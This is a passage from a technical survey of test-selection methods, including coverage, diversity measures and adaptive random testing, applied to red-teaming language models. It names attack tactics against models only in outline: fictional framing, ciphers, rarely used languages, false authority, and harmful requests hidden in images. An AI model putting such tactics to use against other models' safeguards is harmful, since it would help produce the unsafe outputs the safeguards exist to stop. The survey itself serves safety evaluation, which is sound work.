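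The study also showed how a suite can gain coverage without becoming more varied. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the altered images as an 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than those of other digits, so making images look like an 8 was an easy way to raise coverage.

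They repeated the analysis on images generated by DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest, and again found no strong positive correlation between coverage and failures. Many of the altered driving scenes were completely white but still labelled with the original steering angle. The correct angle can't be worked out from a blank image, so failures on these images aren't evidence of a fault in the network.

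### The evidence from adversarial images

The results in favour of coverage come mostly from adversarial examples. DeepGauge (2018), which introduced k-multisection coverage, found that adding adversarial images to a test suite tended to raise the suite's score on most of the proposed criteria. This was encouraging because adversarial images are made to cause misclassification.

The pattern does not hold up well on natural images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural images, including *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). The pattern has exceptions even on adversarial images. In *NPC* (2022), replacing some images in a suite of 1,000 with adversarial ones did not always raise coverage.

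*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation. If a tester divides the space of activations finely, adversarial examples turn up almost everywhere in it, while natural images are very sparse. Earlier methods searched for high coverage and adversarial examples at the same time, and the paper argues that the search for adversarial examples probably found the failures, with high coverage contributing little.

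A later experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports this. They altered 1,000 images as an attack would, but kept only alterations that left the network's answer unchanged. Most coverage criteria gave these images a higher score than the full test set of 10,000, although the alterations had caused no new failures. Unusual activations apparently raised the scores whether or not the network got the image wrong.

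Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute this reading. They argue that the altered images lie closer to the point where the network would change its answer, which makes them useful for testing later versions. They tried both kinds of image on 101 copies of a network with planted faults. The altered images exposed 46 of the faulty copies and the originals 44. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it suggests they are no worse.

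A score that separates attacks from ordinary inputs doesn't help testers choose among red-team prompts, which are all attacks. In the running example, the target model fails on only 40 of the 1,000 prompts. So the fact that red-team prompts are attacks doesn't make the adversarial results more relevant to safety testing than the results on natural images.

Piat and colleagues tested a related theory, that attacks exploit neurons left unused in training. They trained some networks to activate their neurons more evenly and then attacked them. On photographs of house numbers, a normally trained network kept 24% accuracy under one strong attack. Training for coverage raised this to 47%, and training on adversarial images raised it to 88%. Combining the two kinds of training never beat training on adversarial images alone. Coverage helped a little in training, but that does not make it a good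 way to choose tests.

### Newer criteria and their critics

Researchers have continued to propose criteria. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes some that group similar activation patterns and others that trace the influence of neurons through several layers. Yuan and colleagues introduced one of the most prominent, neural coverage, in 2023. It measures how widely each neuron's activations vary across the suite and how the neurons vary together, without using a threshold.

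Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that this score is not really a coverage criterion, because adding a test to a suite can lower it, which should never happen with coverage. Suppose two inputs give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite has tested more.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any input that failed to raise the score, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the score reflects little of the rest of the network.

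More broadly, they criticize how researchers judge these criteria. A suite made entirely of unusual cases can find many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves ordinary cases untested. Coverage, diversity and the ability to find faults are different properties, so researchers cannot assume that a suite with more of one has more of another. They recommend testing criteria directly against real or planted faults.

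### Diversity against seven coverage criteria

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared diversity and coverage on the same suites. They used four collections of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), and house numbers (SVHN). They tested five types of network, in six pairings of a network with a collection. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 88%, so failures were much more common than in the running example.

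To measure diversity, the study used VGG-16, a separate network already trained on millions of photographs, to turn each image into a list of numbers. These numbers, or features, reflect properties such as shape and colour, so similar images tend to get similar lists. The method works without accessing or running the network under test.

Let V be a table with one row for each image in the suite and one column for each feature, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Geometric diversity is

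G = det(V Vᵀ)

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped and det is the determinant. The result is the square of the volume that the rows span. With two images and two features, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and G is 1. If the second row is (0.8, 0.6) instead, the two images are more alike and G falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Two identical images span no area, so G is 0.

A single duplicate therefore reduces a whole suite's score to zero, so the researchers had to remove duplicates first. The score is also zero when a suite has more images than features. A suite of 100 prompts would be within that limit if an encoder represented each prompt with several hundred features.

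In tests on sets of 100 images drawn from one to ten classes, geometric diversity rose steadily as the number of classes increased. A simpler measure based on the standard deviation of each feature mostly rose too. A third, normalized compression distance, hardly changed and was dropped.

Counting faults was harder than counting failures. The researchers took all the images that a network misclassified, including training images, and described each by its VGG-16 features, its correct label and the network's wrong label. They then used a clustering algorithm to group similar images and counted each cluster as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per network.

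To check that the clusters were meaningful, they took each of the ten largest, retrained two of the networks on 85% of its images, and tested them on the other 15%. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters.

In the main experiment, they drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They calculated the Spearman correlation between each suite's score and the number of fault clusters it hit. The correlation is 1 if the two measures rank the suites identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table gives the range across the five sizes for three of the six combinations. The last column counts the significant positive correlations across all six.

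| Score | MNIST, LeNet-1 | MNIST, LeNet-5 | Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | Significant, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.32 | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 to 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.34 | 0.03 to 0.18 | 10 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | −0.06 to 0.24 | −0.07 to 0.29 | −0.06 to 0.25 | 2 of 30 |
| K-multisection coverage | −0.03 to 0.22 | −0.13 to 0.19 | 0.18 to 0.36 | 5 of 30 |
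| Top-k coverage | 0.02 to 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.06 to 0.22 | 4 of 30 |

The other four coverage criteria did no better. One version of surprise coverage had three significant correlations and the other had none, while the two criteria based on unusual activations had two each. In total, 18 of the 210 correlations for coverage were significant and positive.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers also compared both kinds of score with the share of misclassified images and found no significant correlation for either. They suspected that large numbers of similar failures were hiding the effect, so they turned to clusters. That is reasonable if the aim is to find distinct faults. The study gives no reason to prefer diversity to coverage, or either to random choice, if an evaluator wants as many failures as possible.

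Diverse suites also rarely had higher coverage. Only 13 of 175 correlations between geometric diversity and the coverage criteria were significant and positive. Spreading out the inputs raised code coverage in the UNIX programs described earlier, but testers of neural networks can't count on diverse inputs to raise coverage.

### How much a correlation of 0.3 is worth

A correlation of 0.3 is modest. Its square is 0.09, so the diversity ranking accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the fault ranking. If an evaluator took two random suites of the same size and kept the more diverse one, it would expose more faults than the other roughly 60% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% if the evaluator chose by coin toss.

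The gap between diversity and coverage is also smaller than the counts of significant results suggest. With 60 suites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant. Diversity's correlations were usually just above that threshold and coverage's were usually below it, but a difference between 0.3 and 0.2 could easily be chance. On Fashion-MNIST, k-multisection coverage did about as well as geometric diversity. Chance alone would produce only about five significant positive correlations in 210, so coverage may also track failures slightly.

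The better argument for diversity is that its correlation was positive in every setting, while the correlations for the coverage scores often changed sign. But this consistency is surprising. If the true correlation is about 0.3, roughly a third of the 30 tests should have missed significance by chance, yet all 30 were significant. The settings may overlap in ways that make the results more alike. The finding needs to be repeated on new suites before anyone relies on it.

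The experiment also didn't test suites selected for diversity. All its suites were random, so they probably differed little in diversity, and a suite chosen to be as diverse as possible would be much more diverse than any of them. It might expose many more faults than these correlations suggest, or the benefit of added diversity might level off.

### The same features on both sides

The diversity score and the fault clusters are both computed from VGG-16 features. If a suite's images are spread widely through that feature space, its misclassified images will tend to be spread widely too, and so fall into more clusters, even if the clusters are unrelated to why the network failed. Some positive correlation could therefore arise even if more diverse suites expose no additional weaknesses.

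Coverage had no such advantage because it depends on the activations of the network under test. Clustering the failures by those activations instead would have favoured coverage.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues recognised a version of this problem. They clustered the whole test set, including correctly classified images, and counted how many of these general clusters each suite covered. If variety alone explained their result, suites that covered more general clusters should also have covered more fault clusters. Across eight settings, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.17, and none was significantly positive. They concluded that there was no confounding.

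This is only partly reassuring. The check covered two of the six combinations of network and images, and it may have been insensitive. If the general clusters were large, almost every suite of several hundred images would include images from nearly all of them, so the count would hardly vary and couldn't correlate with anything. The check also kept the shared features. A more convincing test would measure diversity with one network's features and build the fault clusters from another's, or use planted faults with known causes.

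The retraining check doesn't settle this either, because the clusters contain similar images with the same kind of wrong label. Training on most of a cluster should help with the rest whether or not one underlying weakness caused the failures. Until someone separates the two measurements, 0.3 is best treated as an optimistic estimate.

The same problem arises with language models if an evaluator picks prompts that are far apart according to one encoder, then counts faults by clustering the successful prompts with the same encoder. The comparison will favour diversity from the start.

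### Choosing inputs the classifier is unsure about

A different approach uses the probabilities that the classifier gives to each class. If it spreads them over several classes, it is more likely to be wrong. DeepGini, a method from Feng and colleagues, scores this uncertainty as

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²)

where the p's are the probabilities of the m classes. With three classes and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is 0.04. With 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it is 0.66, close to the maximum of two thirds. The tester runs the images with the highest scores first.

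Uncertainty tracks failures better than coverage does. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which uncertainty scores had medium to strong correlations with misclassification, while coverage had weak correlations or none. Testers can measure uncertainty without access to the network's internals, but they must run every candidate and see the probabilities. Uncertainty scores can also miss mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence, and they are unreliable when the classifier is poorly trained.

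Selecting by uncertainty alone may also pick many similar images, for example dozens of digits halfway between a 4 and a 9. DeepGD, the 2023 paper's method, therefore combines uncertainty with geometric diversity. It starts with random suites of a fixed size and repeatedly recombines the better ones to find suites with both high average uncertainty and a high diversity score. Unlike adaptive random testing, it scores whole suites instead of adding one input at a time.

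Across four image datasets and five networks, DeepGD consistently found more faults than nine other selection methods, beating the second-best by up to 4 percentage points. Coverage-based methods did poorly, and random selection was generally far behind. The ranking of the other methods varied with the network and test suite size.

DeepGD uses VGG-16 both to measure diversity and to define the fault clusters, so it has the same overlap as the earlier study. A lead of up to 4 points is small enough that the overlap might explain much of it. The overlap is less likely to explain the large lead over random selection, since choosing uncertain images produces more failures however the researchers group them.

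Uncertainty is harder to use on safety prompts than on images. A classifier assigns probabilities to the answers that the tester will mark right or wrong, but a language model assigns them to the next piece of text. Those probabilities can be spread over many wordings of a refusal even when the model is unlikely to comply. Outside testers may also be unable to see these probabilities, but they can always compare the prompts.

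## What should count as distance between two prompts?

No single distance suits every safety evaluation. A distance based on wording treats a paraphrase as a new test, and one based on meaning can miss a change of tactic. These errors affect adaptive random testing (ART) because it runs the candidate farthest from earlier tests by the chosen distance. In *Enhancing and Evaluating Software Test Case Diversity*, Elgendy (2025) counted 79 similarity measures in 167 papers on diversity-based testing, so testers have many to choose from.

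### Three distances between texts

Normalized compression distance (NCD) uses a file compressor such as gzip, which saves space by storing repeated text only once. Two similar texts therefore take less space compressed together than apart. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined end to end,

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Normalized compression distance (NCD) is near 0 for almost identical texts and about 1 for texts with nothing in common. It needs no training and works on any kind of data, but it can fail on short prompts. In *Test Set Diameter*, Feldt, Poulding and colleagues (2015) found that some fast compressors leave anything under 128 bytes unchanged. With such a compressor, two identical 60-byte prompts take up 120 bytes together, so the distance is (120 − 60) / 60 = 1, the same as for unrelated prompts.

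The n-gram cosine distance counts short runs of text. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or characters. If the vectors a and b list how often each n-gram occurs in the two texts,

d(x, y) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching counts and |a| is the length of the vector a. The distance is 1 if the texts share no n-grams.

Embedding distance usually applies the same formula to vectors from a sentence encoder, a neural network trained to produce similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. Sentence-BERT is a common choice.

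Suppose an evaluator has run the prompt "How do I bake bread at home?" and has two candidates for the next test. One is a paraphrase, "What is a good way to make bread in my kitchen?" The other is a different request in the same sentence frame, "How do I grow mint at home?"

The NCD row in the table uses a toy compressor that stores each distinct word once, as one unit. The first prompt and the mint prompt each compress to 7 units, and the two together compress to 9, so their NCD is (9 − 7) / 7 = 0.29. The last row uses three hand-assigned features in place of a real encoder: baking, gardening and doing something at home. Both bread prompts get the vector (1, 0, 1), and the mint prompt gets (0, 1, 1).

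| Distance from the first prompt | Paraphrase | Same frame, different request |
|---|---|---|
| NCD, toy compressor | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Cosine, single words | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Cosine, pairs of words | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cosine, hand-assigned meaning | 0.00 | 0.50 |

ART would pick the paraphrase under any of the first three distances and the mint question under the last. A real encoder would not give the paraphrase a distance of exactly zero, but it should rank the prompts in the same order. The paraphrase may be the better choice if failures depend on how the user asks, but it adds almost nothing if they depend on what the user asks for.

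### Scoring a whole suite

ART compares each candidate only with its nearest neighbour in the reference set. Other methods score the suite as a whole.

The simplest such score is the average distance between all pairs of prompts, but it can be high for a suite with little variety. Suppose prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1. A suite with 50 prompts at each end has an average distance of about 0.5, while 100 evenly spaced prompts average about 0.34. ART's rule avoids this problem because it uses the distance to the nearest prompt, which is zero for an exact repeat.

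Test set diameter, the measure that Feldt and colleagues proposed, extends NCD to a whole set X:

NCD₁(X) = (C(X) − min C(x)) / max C(X without x)

The minimum is over the single items in X, and the maximum is over the sets left after removing one item. To choose a suite, their procedure starts with the full pool and repeatedly removes the item whose removal leaves the set with the largest compressed size. With the toy compressor and the three example prompts, removing the first leaves 18 distinct words, more than removing either of the others, so the procedure keeps the bread paraphrase and the mint question.

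Unlike ART, this procedure starts with the whole pool and removes inputs, and it uses no random candidates. It is also slower. When Yoon and colleagues chose 500 inputs from a pool of 1,000, this procedure took 1,648 seconds, while ART with NCD took 67. The gap would be wider for a suite of 100, since ART would stop sooner and this procedure would have more inputs to remove.

A determinantal point process draws a suite at random but makes diverse suites more likely. Let M be a table of the similarities between all pairs of prompts, and let M(J, J) be the part of it that covers suite J. For suites of a fixed size, *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) gives the probability of drawing J as

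P(J) = det M(J, J) / (sum of det M(K, K) over every suite K of that size)

As in geometric diversity, the determinant is zero if the suite contains a duplicate. The two bread prompts count as duplicates under the hand-assigned features, so the process never draws them together. A suite of two always contains the mint prompt and one of the bread prompts, with either bread prompt equally likely.

Unlike ART, a determinantal point process can take a prompt's quality into account. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) multiplies each item's vector by a quality score, so a suite is more likely to be selected when its items are better or more varied. An evaluator could give low scores to prompts that look broken.

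The Vendi score estimates how many different items a set effectively contains. As Friedman and Dieng (2022) define it in *The Vendi Score*, the evaluator divides the similarity table by the number of items n and finds its eigenvalues λ, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

This score is n if all n items are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all identical. The first bread prompt and the mint prompt score 1.75. Adding the bread paraphrase lowers the score to 1.67, because two thirds of the set is now about bread. The determinant for the same three prompts would be zero.

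The Vendi score measures a finished suite, so an evaluator who uses it to select prompts has to search for a high-scoring combination. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting to the score, called the order. It finds that the infinite order is more sensitive to duplicates and that low orders are more sensitive to rare items, so a low order would suit a search for unusual faults.

### Do these measures match human judgement?

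Embedding measures usually match human judgement better than measures of wording do. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) showed people 105 pairs of chatbot responses and asked whether a user would find the two meaningfully different. Eleven people judged each pair. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the majority vote.

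| Measure | Correlation with human vote |
|---|---|
| Compression (gzip) | 0.28 |
| Vocabulary | 0.63 |
| Embedding | 0.78 |
| Language models told which differences matter | 0.90 to 0.94 |

The correlation for compression may be misleadingly low. Within four of the seven task types, it was between 0.59 and 0.72. Pooling the tasks probably lowered the overall figure because they call for responses of very different lengths.

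*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested 12 diversity measures on sets of short sentences. On the main dataset, embedding measures agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse 72–81% of the time, compared with 48–74% for measures of wording. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on about 81% of a sample of 70 pairs. The judges agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how closely any measure could match them. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also found that people agreed less about the diversity of stories than about their quality.

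New measures do not always improve on embeddings. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) scores diversity by how much earlier texts help a language model predict later ones. On texts that people wrote to be either similar or varied, this measure was 4–21% less accurate than a Sentence-BERT measure. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between its measure and the number of groups into which people sorted the texts, but this result is based on only ten batches of 20 texts.

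Another way to validate a measure is to apply it to collections whose diversity is known. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in how many topics they covered, how evenly the sentences were spread across topics, or how far apart the topics were. They checked whether 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. Average pairwise distance did poorly, and they advise against using it. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order, and the best measure, graph entropy, reached 0.88.

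Chamfer distance, the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, scored 0.82 and was one of the two measures recommended for detecting the number of topics. This is encouraging for ART, which also relies on nearest neighbours. The logarithm of the determinant ranked simulated data perfectly by how far apart the groups were, but its correlation fell to 0.24 on real sentences.

These results depend on the encoder. Average pairwise distance detected the number of topics poorly with two encoders and reasonably well with a third. With an encoder trained on writing style, no measure captured differences in topic.

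None of these studies examined whether two red-team prompts test the same weakness. People might also call two prompts equivalent even when the target model refuses one and complies with the other.

### What misleads a distance on safety prompts

Length is one of the strongest confounds. Feldt and colleagues found that their procedure picked long inputs first, with a rank correlation of 0.93–0.96 between length and order of selection. Longer inputs have more room to differ and exercise more of a program. Diverse suites needed 77–83% fewer inputs than random ones to reach 95% of the best available code coverage, but only 49–70% fewer when all inputs were about 100 bytes long, so part of the original advantage came from length. An evaluator can check for this effect by comparing the lengths of the chosen prompts with those of the pool, or reduce it by selecting separately within bands of similar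 length.

Embedding similarity also misses small changes that matter in long texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared two long sentences about grant funding that differed by two words and had an embedding similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98, although the two sentences then had opposite meanings. A long, harmless prompt could have an equally high similarity to a copy with one dangerous clause added.

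Shared templates cause a similar problem. Suppose two prompts use the same 190-word story but end in different ten-word requests. If no word repeats within a prompt and the requests share no words, the single-word cosine distance is only 0.05. Without the story it would be 1. The problem is extreme in two attack families from *PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of attacks on models that read both images and text. Both families use a fixed instruction and hide the harmful request in an image, so the text of their prompts is close to 100% similar whatever the request.

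ART would run few prompts from such a family. If the story itself causes the failures, as with fictional framing in the running example, a few are enough to expose the fault. But if the model complies with only some of the requests inside the story, ART could easily miss those requests.

Distances based on wording lead to the opposite error when a pool contains many versions of one request, because each version counts as new. Duplication is common in safety data. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, were nearly identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95. An embedding distance should catch many repeats that differ in wording, but it may also treat a new tactic as a repeat if the request stays the same.

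The conflict is clearer when the language changes. A translated prompt shares few words with the original, so distances based on wording put it far away, while a multilingual encoder trained to match translations puts it close. In the running example, eight failures occur because the request is in a rarely used language, so an encoder that ignores language would hide the difference that causes them.

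It is harder to predict how distance measures will treat encoded text. If two prompts use the same letter-substitution cipher, repeated patterns survive and NCD can still detect them. If each prompt uses a different cipher, NCD will probably treat them all as unrelated. A sentence encoder may instead group them together as gibberish, whatever requests they encode. Yoon and colleagues suggest that embeddings also represent strings of brackets poorly.

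### Outliers and broken prompts

ART can strongly favor outliers. Suppose one of the 1,000 prompts is so unusual that ART selects it whenever it is among the ten candidates. Over a suite of 100, that prompt has about a 65% chance of being drawn as a candidate at least once, and so of being run, compared with a 10% chance of being run under random selection.

Selecting the outlier helps the evaluator if it is the single prompt that exposes the false-authority fault. But suppose the pool also contains 20 garbled prompts, each far from everything else. ART would run about 13 of them, or 13% of the budget, while random selection would run about two. Comparing the whole pool at each step, instead of ten random candidates, would select even more of them, probably all 20.

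Better distance measures still favor nonsense, because nonsense is unlike ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for nonsensical sentences and compared them with sensible ones containing the same required words. The average embedding distance was 42 on their scale for the nonsense and 27 for the sensible sentences. Randomly shuffling the words of the sensible sentences also raised the average distance slightly.

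Filtering the pool first can remove useful tests along with the broken ones. An automatic filter that discards text to which a language model assigns a low probability would remove garbled prompts. But it could also remove the cipher prompts and those in a rarely used language, and the evaluation would then miss two of the five faults. It is safer for a person to read each prompt only when ART selects it, and to replace it if it is broken. This also takes less work than reading the whole pool, since in the example the person would read about 115 prompts instead of 1,000.

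Clustering the prompts first limits how much any one kind can contribute. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) used embeddings and k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups, to reduce more than 22,000 harmful prompts to a representative subset. However, rare prompts can end up in groups with more common ones. With 100 groups for 1,000 prompts, the false-authority prompt might share a group with nine others on the same topic. Picking one prompt at random from each group would then give it a 10% chance of selection, the same as picking 100 prompts at random from the full set. K-means may also put a garbled prompt in a group of its own, which guarantees that the evaluator runs it.

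### Topic, tactic and hidden states

An evaluator who knows which differences matter can build them into the distance. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), which builds tests for models that read images and text, scores each candidate partly by its distance from the nearest item already chosen and partly by how much it would even out the number of items in each category of harm. The second part resembles a coverage criterion because it rewards filling gaps in a fixed list, but the list describes the inputs rather than the model's internals.

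Labeling prompts by tactic would suit the running example better, since each of its faults corresponds to a way of asking. A suite that included every tactic would have a good chance of exposing all five faults. But someone has to list the tactics first, and prompts that use an unlisted tactic may get the wrong label.

The judges in the study by Jain and colleagues succeeded, which suggests that a language model could compare prompts if told to look for differences in tactic. For a suite of 100 tests, comparing every candidate with every earlier test would take up to 49,500 comparisons. Labelling each prompt once by tactic would take 1,000 calls, but it would miss differences between prompts that use the same tactic.

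A distance can also use the target model's hidden states, which might reflect differences that affect the model's behaviour but that a separate encoder misses. However, hidden states do not simply represent meaning. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with their passive versions, which mean the same thing, and with versions that swapped the two people. In four language models, similarity between hidden states followed sentence structure and not who did what, unlike people's ratings of the same sentences.

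The distance between two prompts also depends on which layer the hidden states come from. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Sentences with the same structure but unrelated meanings had similar hidden states at every layer. Paraphrases had dissimilar states in the early layers and similar ones in the middle. Averaging the states over several words, instead of keeping them in order, weakened the effect of structure and strengthened the effect of meaning. An evaluator who wants a distance based on meaning should therefore average the states from a middle layer.

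The main practical advantage of diversity over coverage is that it works with black-box access, and measuring distance with the target's hidden states gives that up. An outside tester could use an open model's hidden states instead, but these may not reflect the target's weaknesses.

ART on the target's hidden states is close to surprise coverage, which also measures distances between activation patterns. The difference is that ART has no fixed set of regions to fill and no point at which coverage is complete. If the evaluator divides the space of hidden states into regions and counts how many the suite reaches, the method becomes a coverage criterion, and it matters which directions in that space relate to safety.

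## Does spreading prompts apart find language-model failures sooner?

Spreading prompts apart finds failures slightly sooner on average, but the gain depends on the task and the distance measure. The main evidence is an experiment in which Yoon and colleagues tried adaptive random testing on 46 ordinary language tasks. Failures appeared slightly earlier than in random order when the distance was based on compression, but there was no significant gain when it was based on embeddings. Later studies suggest that part of the benefit may come from picking longer or harder inputs.

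### Drawing candidates from a fixed pool

The original ART algorithm generates new inputs, but Yoon and colleagues draw candidates from the unused part of a fixed pool. If the suite is the whole pool, the algorithm determines the order in which to run the inputs.

They also tried a selective reference set, which contains only inputs that the model passed. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so they ran each input several times and counted it as passed if at least half the answers were correct. Leaving failures out lets the algorithm return to a weakness it has already found, such as fictional framing in the running example.

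The selective set is slow to use if people judge the responses, because the evaluator needs a verdict on each response before choosing the next prompt. With the full reference set, the order depends only on the text of the prompts, so the evaluator can choose all 100 in advance and run them at once.

### A score for finding failures early

The study measures success by the average percentage of failure detection (APFD), which is higher when failures come earlier in the order. If there are n inputs, and the m failures are at positions r₁ to rₘ,

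APFD = 100 × (1 − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n))

Suppose two prompts in a pool of ten cause failures. An order that puts them second and fifth scores 100 × (1 − 7/20 + 1/20) = 70. An order that puts them sixth and ninth scores 30. Random order scores 50 on average, whatever the failure rate.

Unlike the F-measure, APFD takes every failure into account, not just the first. But it rises by the same amount when a failure moves from 900th place to 800th as when one moves from 150th to 50th. Only the second change would matter to an evaluator who runs 100 prompts.

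### A small average gain on 46 tasks

Yoon and colleagues took 26 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, and 20 from P3, a public collection of prompts. Each task had a fixed template, such as an instruction to count objects, and a pool of inputs to insert into it. The pools held about 100 inputs for BIG-Bench Hard and up to 1,000 for P3. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks and GPT-4o on the P3 tasks. Every input had a known correct answer, and the templates required a fixed answer format, so a program could check the model's answers.

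The study compared random order with adaptive random testing (ART) using three distances: normalized compression distance (NCD), cosine distance on 2-grams, and cosine distance on Sentence-BERT embeddings. It also tested test set diameter, which extends NCD to whole sets. NCD raised APFD, a measure of how early failures are found, by 7.24% on average (p = 0.007), and test set diameter raised it by 7.0% (p = 0.014). The 2-gram and embedding distances gave no significant improvement.

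These percentages are relative to the random score. In points, NCD averaged 53.5 and random order 49.9, a gain of 3.6. In a pool of 1,000 prompts, this would move the average failure from about 500th place to 464th. If the gain were spread smoothly over the order, the first 100 prompts would contain about five of the 40 failures instead of four.

NCD's median gain was even smaller, at just over one point, and it beat random order on 29 of the 46 tasks. Three tasks contributed nearly half of the net gain. The statistical evidence is also modest, since the researchers tested four methods. Multiplying the p-values by four to correct for this gives 0.028 for NCD and 0.056 for test set diameter, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

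The models' answers were also more varied with ART using NCD, containing 9.5% more unique words than with random selection. The answers included the models' reasoning, so the increase could simply come from longer or harder problems that needed more explanation.

### Large gains and losses on single tasks

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows the APFD for eight of them.

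| Task | NCD | Test set diameter | 2-gram | Embedding | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow directions (navigate) | 82.6 | 75.8 | 67.3 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Complete bracket strings (dyck_lang) | 71.3 | 71.6 | 62.7 | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Answer science questions (qasc_qa) | 70.6 | 69.6 | 48.0 | 53.9 | 47.0 |
| Count objects (object_counting) | 60.3 | 80.8 | 51.7 | 26.1 | 50.6 |
| Sort texts into categories (dbpedia) | 51.9 | 50.8 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 50.1 |
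| Judge product reviews (amazon_review) | 45.9 | 44.7 | 56.1 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Reason about coloured objects (colored) | 40.1 | 50.7 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 48.6 |
| Put three objects in order (deduction_3) | 35.6 | 37.2 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 49.9 |

Small differences on a single task mean little. The researchers repeated each P3 experiment only ten times, so the measured averages for random order ranged from 47.0 to 53.1, although the true average is 50. The gaps of 15 points or more are too large for this variation to explain.

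If embeddings represent brackets and lists of directions poorly, as Yoon and colleagues suggest, the embedding distance should perform at chance on those two tasks, and it scored about 50 on both. That doesn't explain its score of 26.1 on counting objects. Reversing the order of those inputs would have scored 73.9, so the distance did carry information about failures, but the inputs it ranked as unusual were mostly ones the model got right.

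The embedding distance did worse than random order on BIG-Bench Hard, averaging 48.5, and better on P3, averaging 52.3. NCD averaged 52.1 on P3, so its overall lead comes from the reasoning problems in BIG-Bench Hard. Red-team prompts are mostly ordinary prose and may have more in common with P3. If so, the experiment gives little reason to prefer NCD to the embedding distance. An evaluator can't tell in advance which distance will work, and the wrong one can be much worse than choosing at random.

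### Leaving failures out of the reference set

With NCD, the selective reference set raised APFD on 32 of the 46 tasks, by 0.96% on average, or about half a point. The improvement was small but statistically significant for every distance the researchers tried.

Using the selective set would probably matter less in the running example, where failures are rare. A suite of 100 prompts might contain four to seven failures, so the selective set would include more than 90 of the prompts already run, and nearly every choice would be the same as with the full set.

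Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. Their method generates new tests and rewards those far from the failures it has already found. They ran more than a million tests on five systems in three settings, including one on safety. The method found fewer failures than the same search without the reward, but more types of failure on all five systems. This supports keeping failed prompts in the reference set when the aim is to find distinct faults.

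### How the tasks differ from a safety evaluation

The 46-task experiment used no safety prompts. A model that gives instructions for a weapon has failed to refuse, which is different from being unable to solve a counting problem. Even if inputs that are hard to answer correctly cluster together, successful attacks may not.

Each task also used the same template for every input, so the distance reflected only the part that changed. A red-team pool mixes topics, tactics and templates, and many of the differences between its prompts may be unrelated to whether an attack works.

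The experiment had no uncertain oracle either, because a program could check every answer. With a selective reference set, a judge's mistakes would also affect which prompts the algorithm chooses next.

Finally, the study did not compare diversity with a coverage criterion. Diversity sometimes beat random order, but that is a much weaker test than beating a good coverage criterion. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models, though later studies have tested related methods.

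### Did the method just pick longer inputs?

One possible explanation for NCD's best results is that it picks long inputs early and the models fail more often on long inputs. Yoon and colleagues did not test this by comparing their method with running the longest inputs first.

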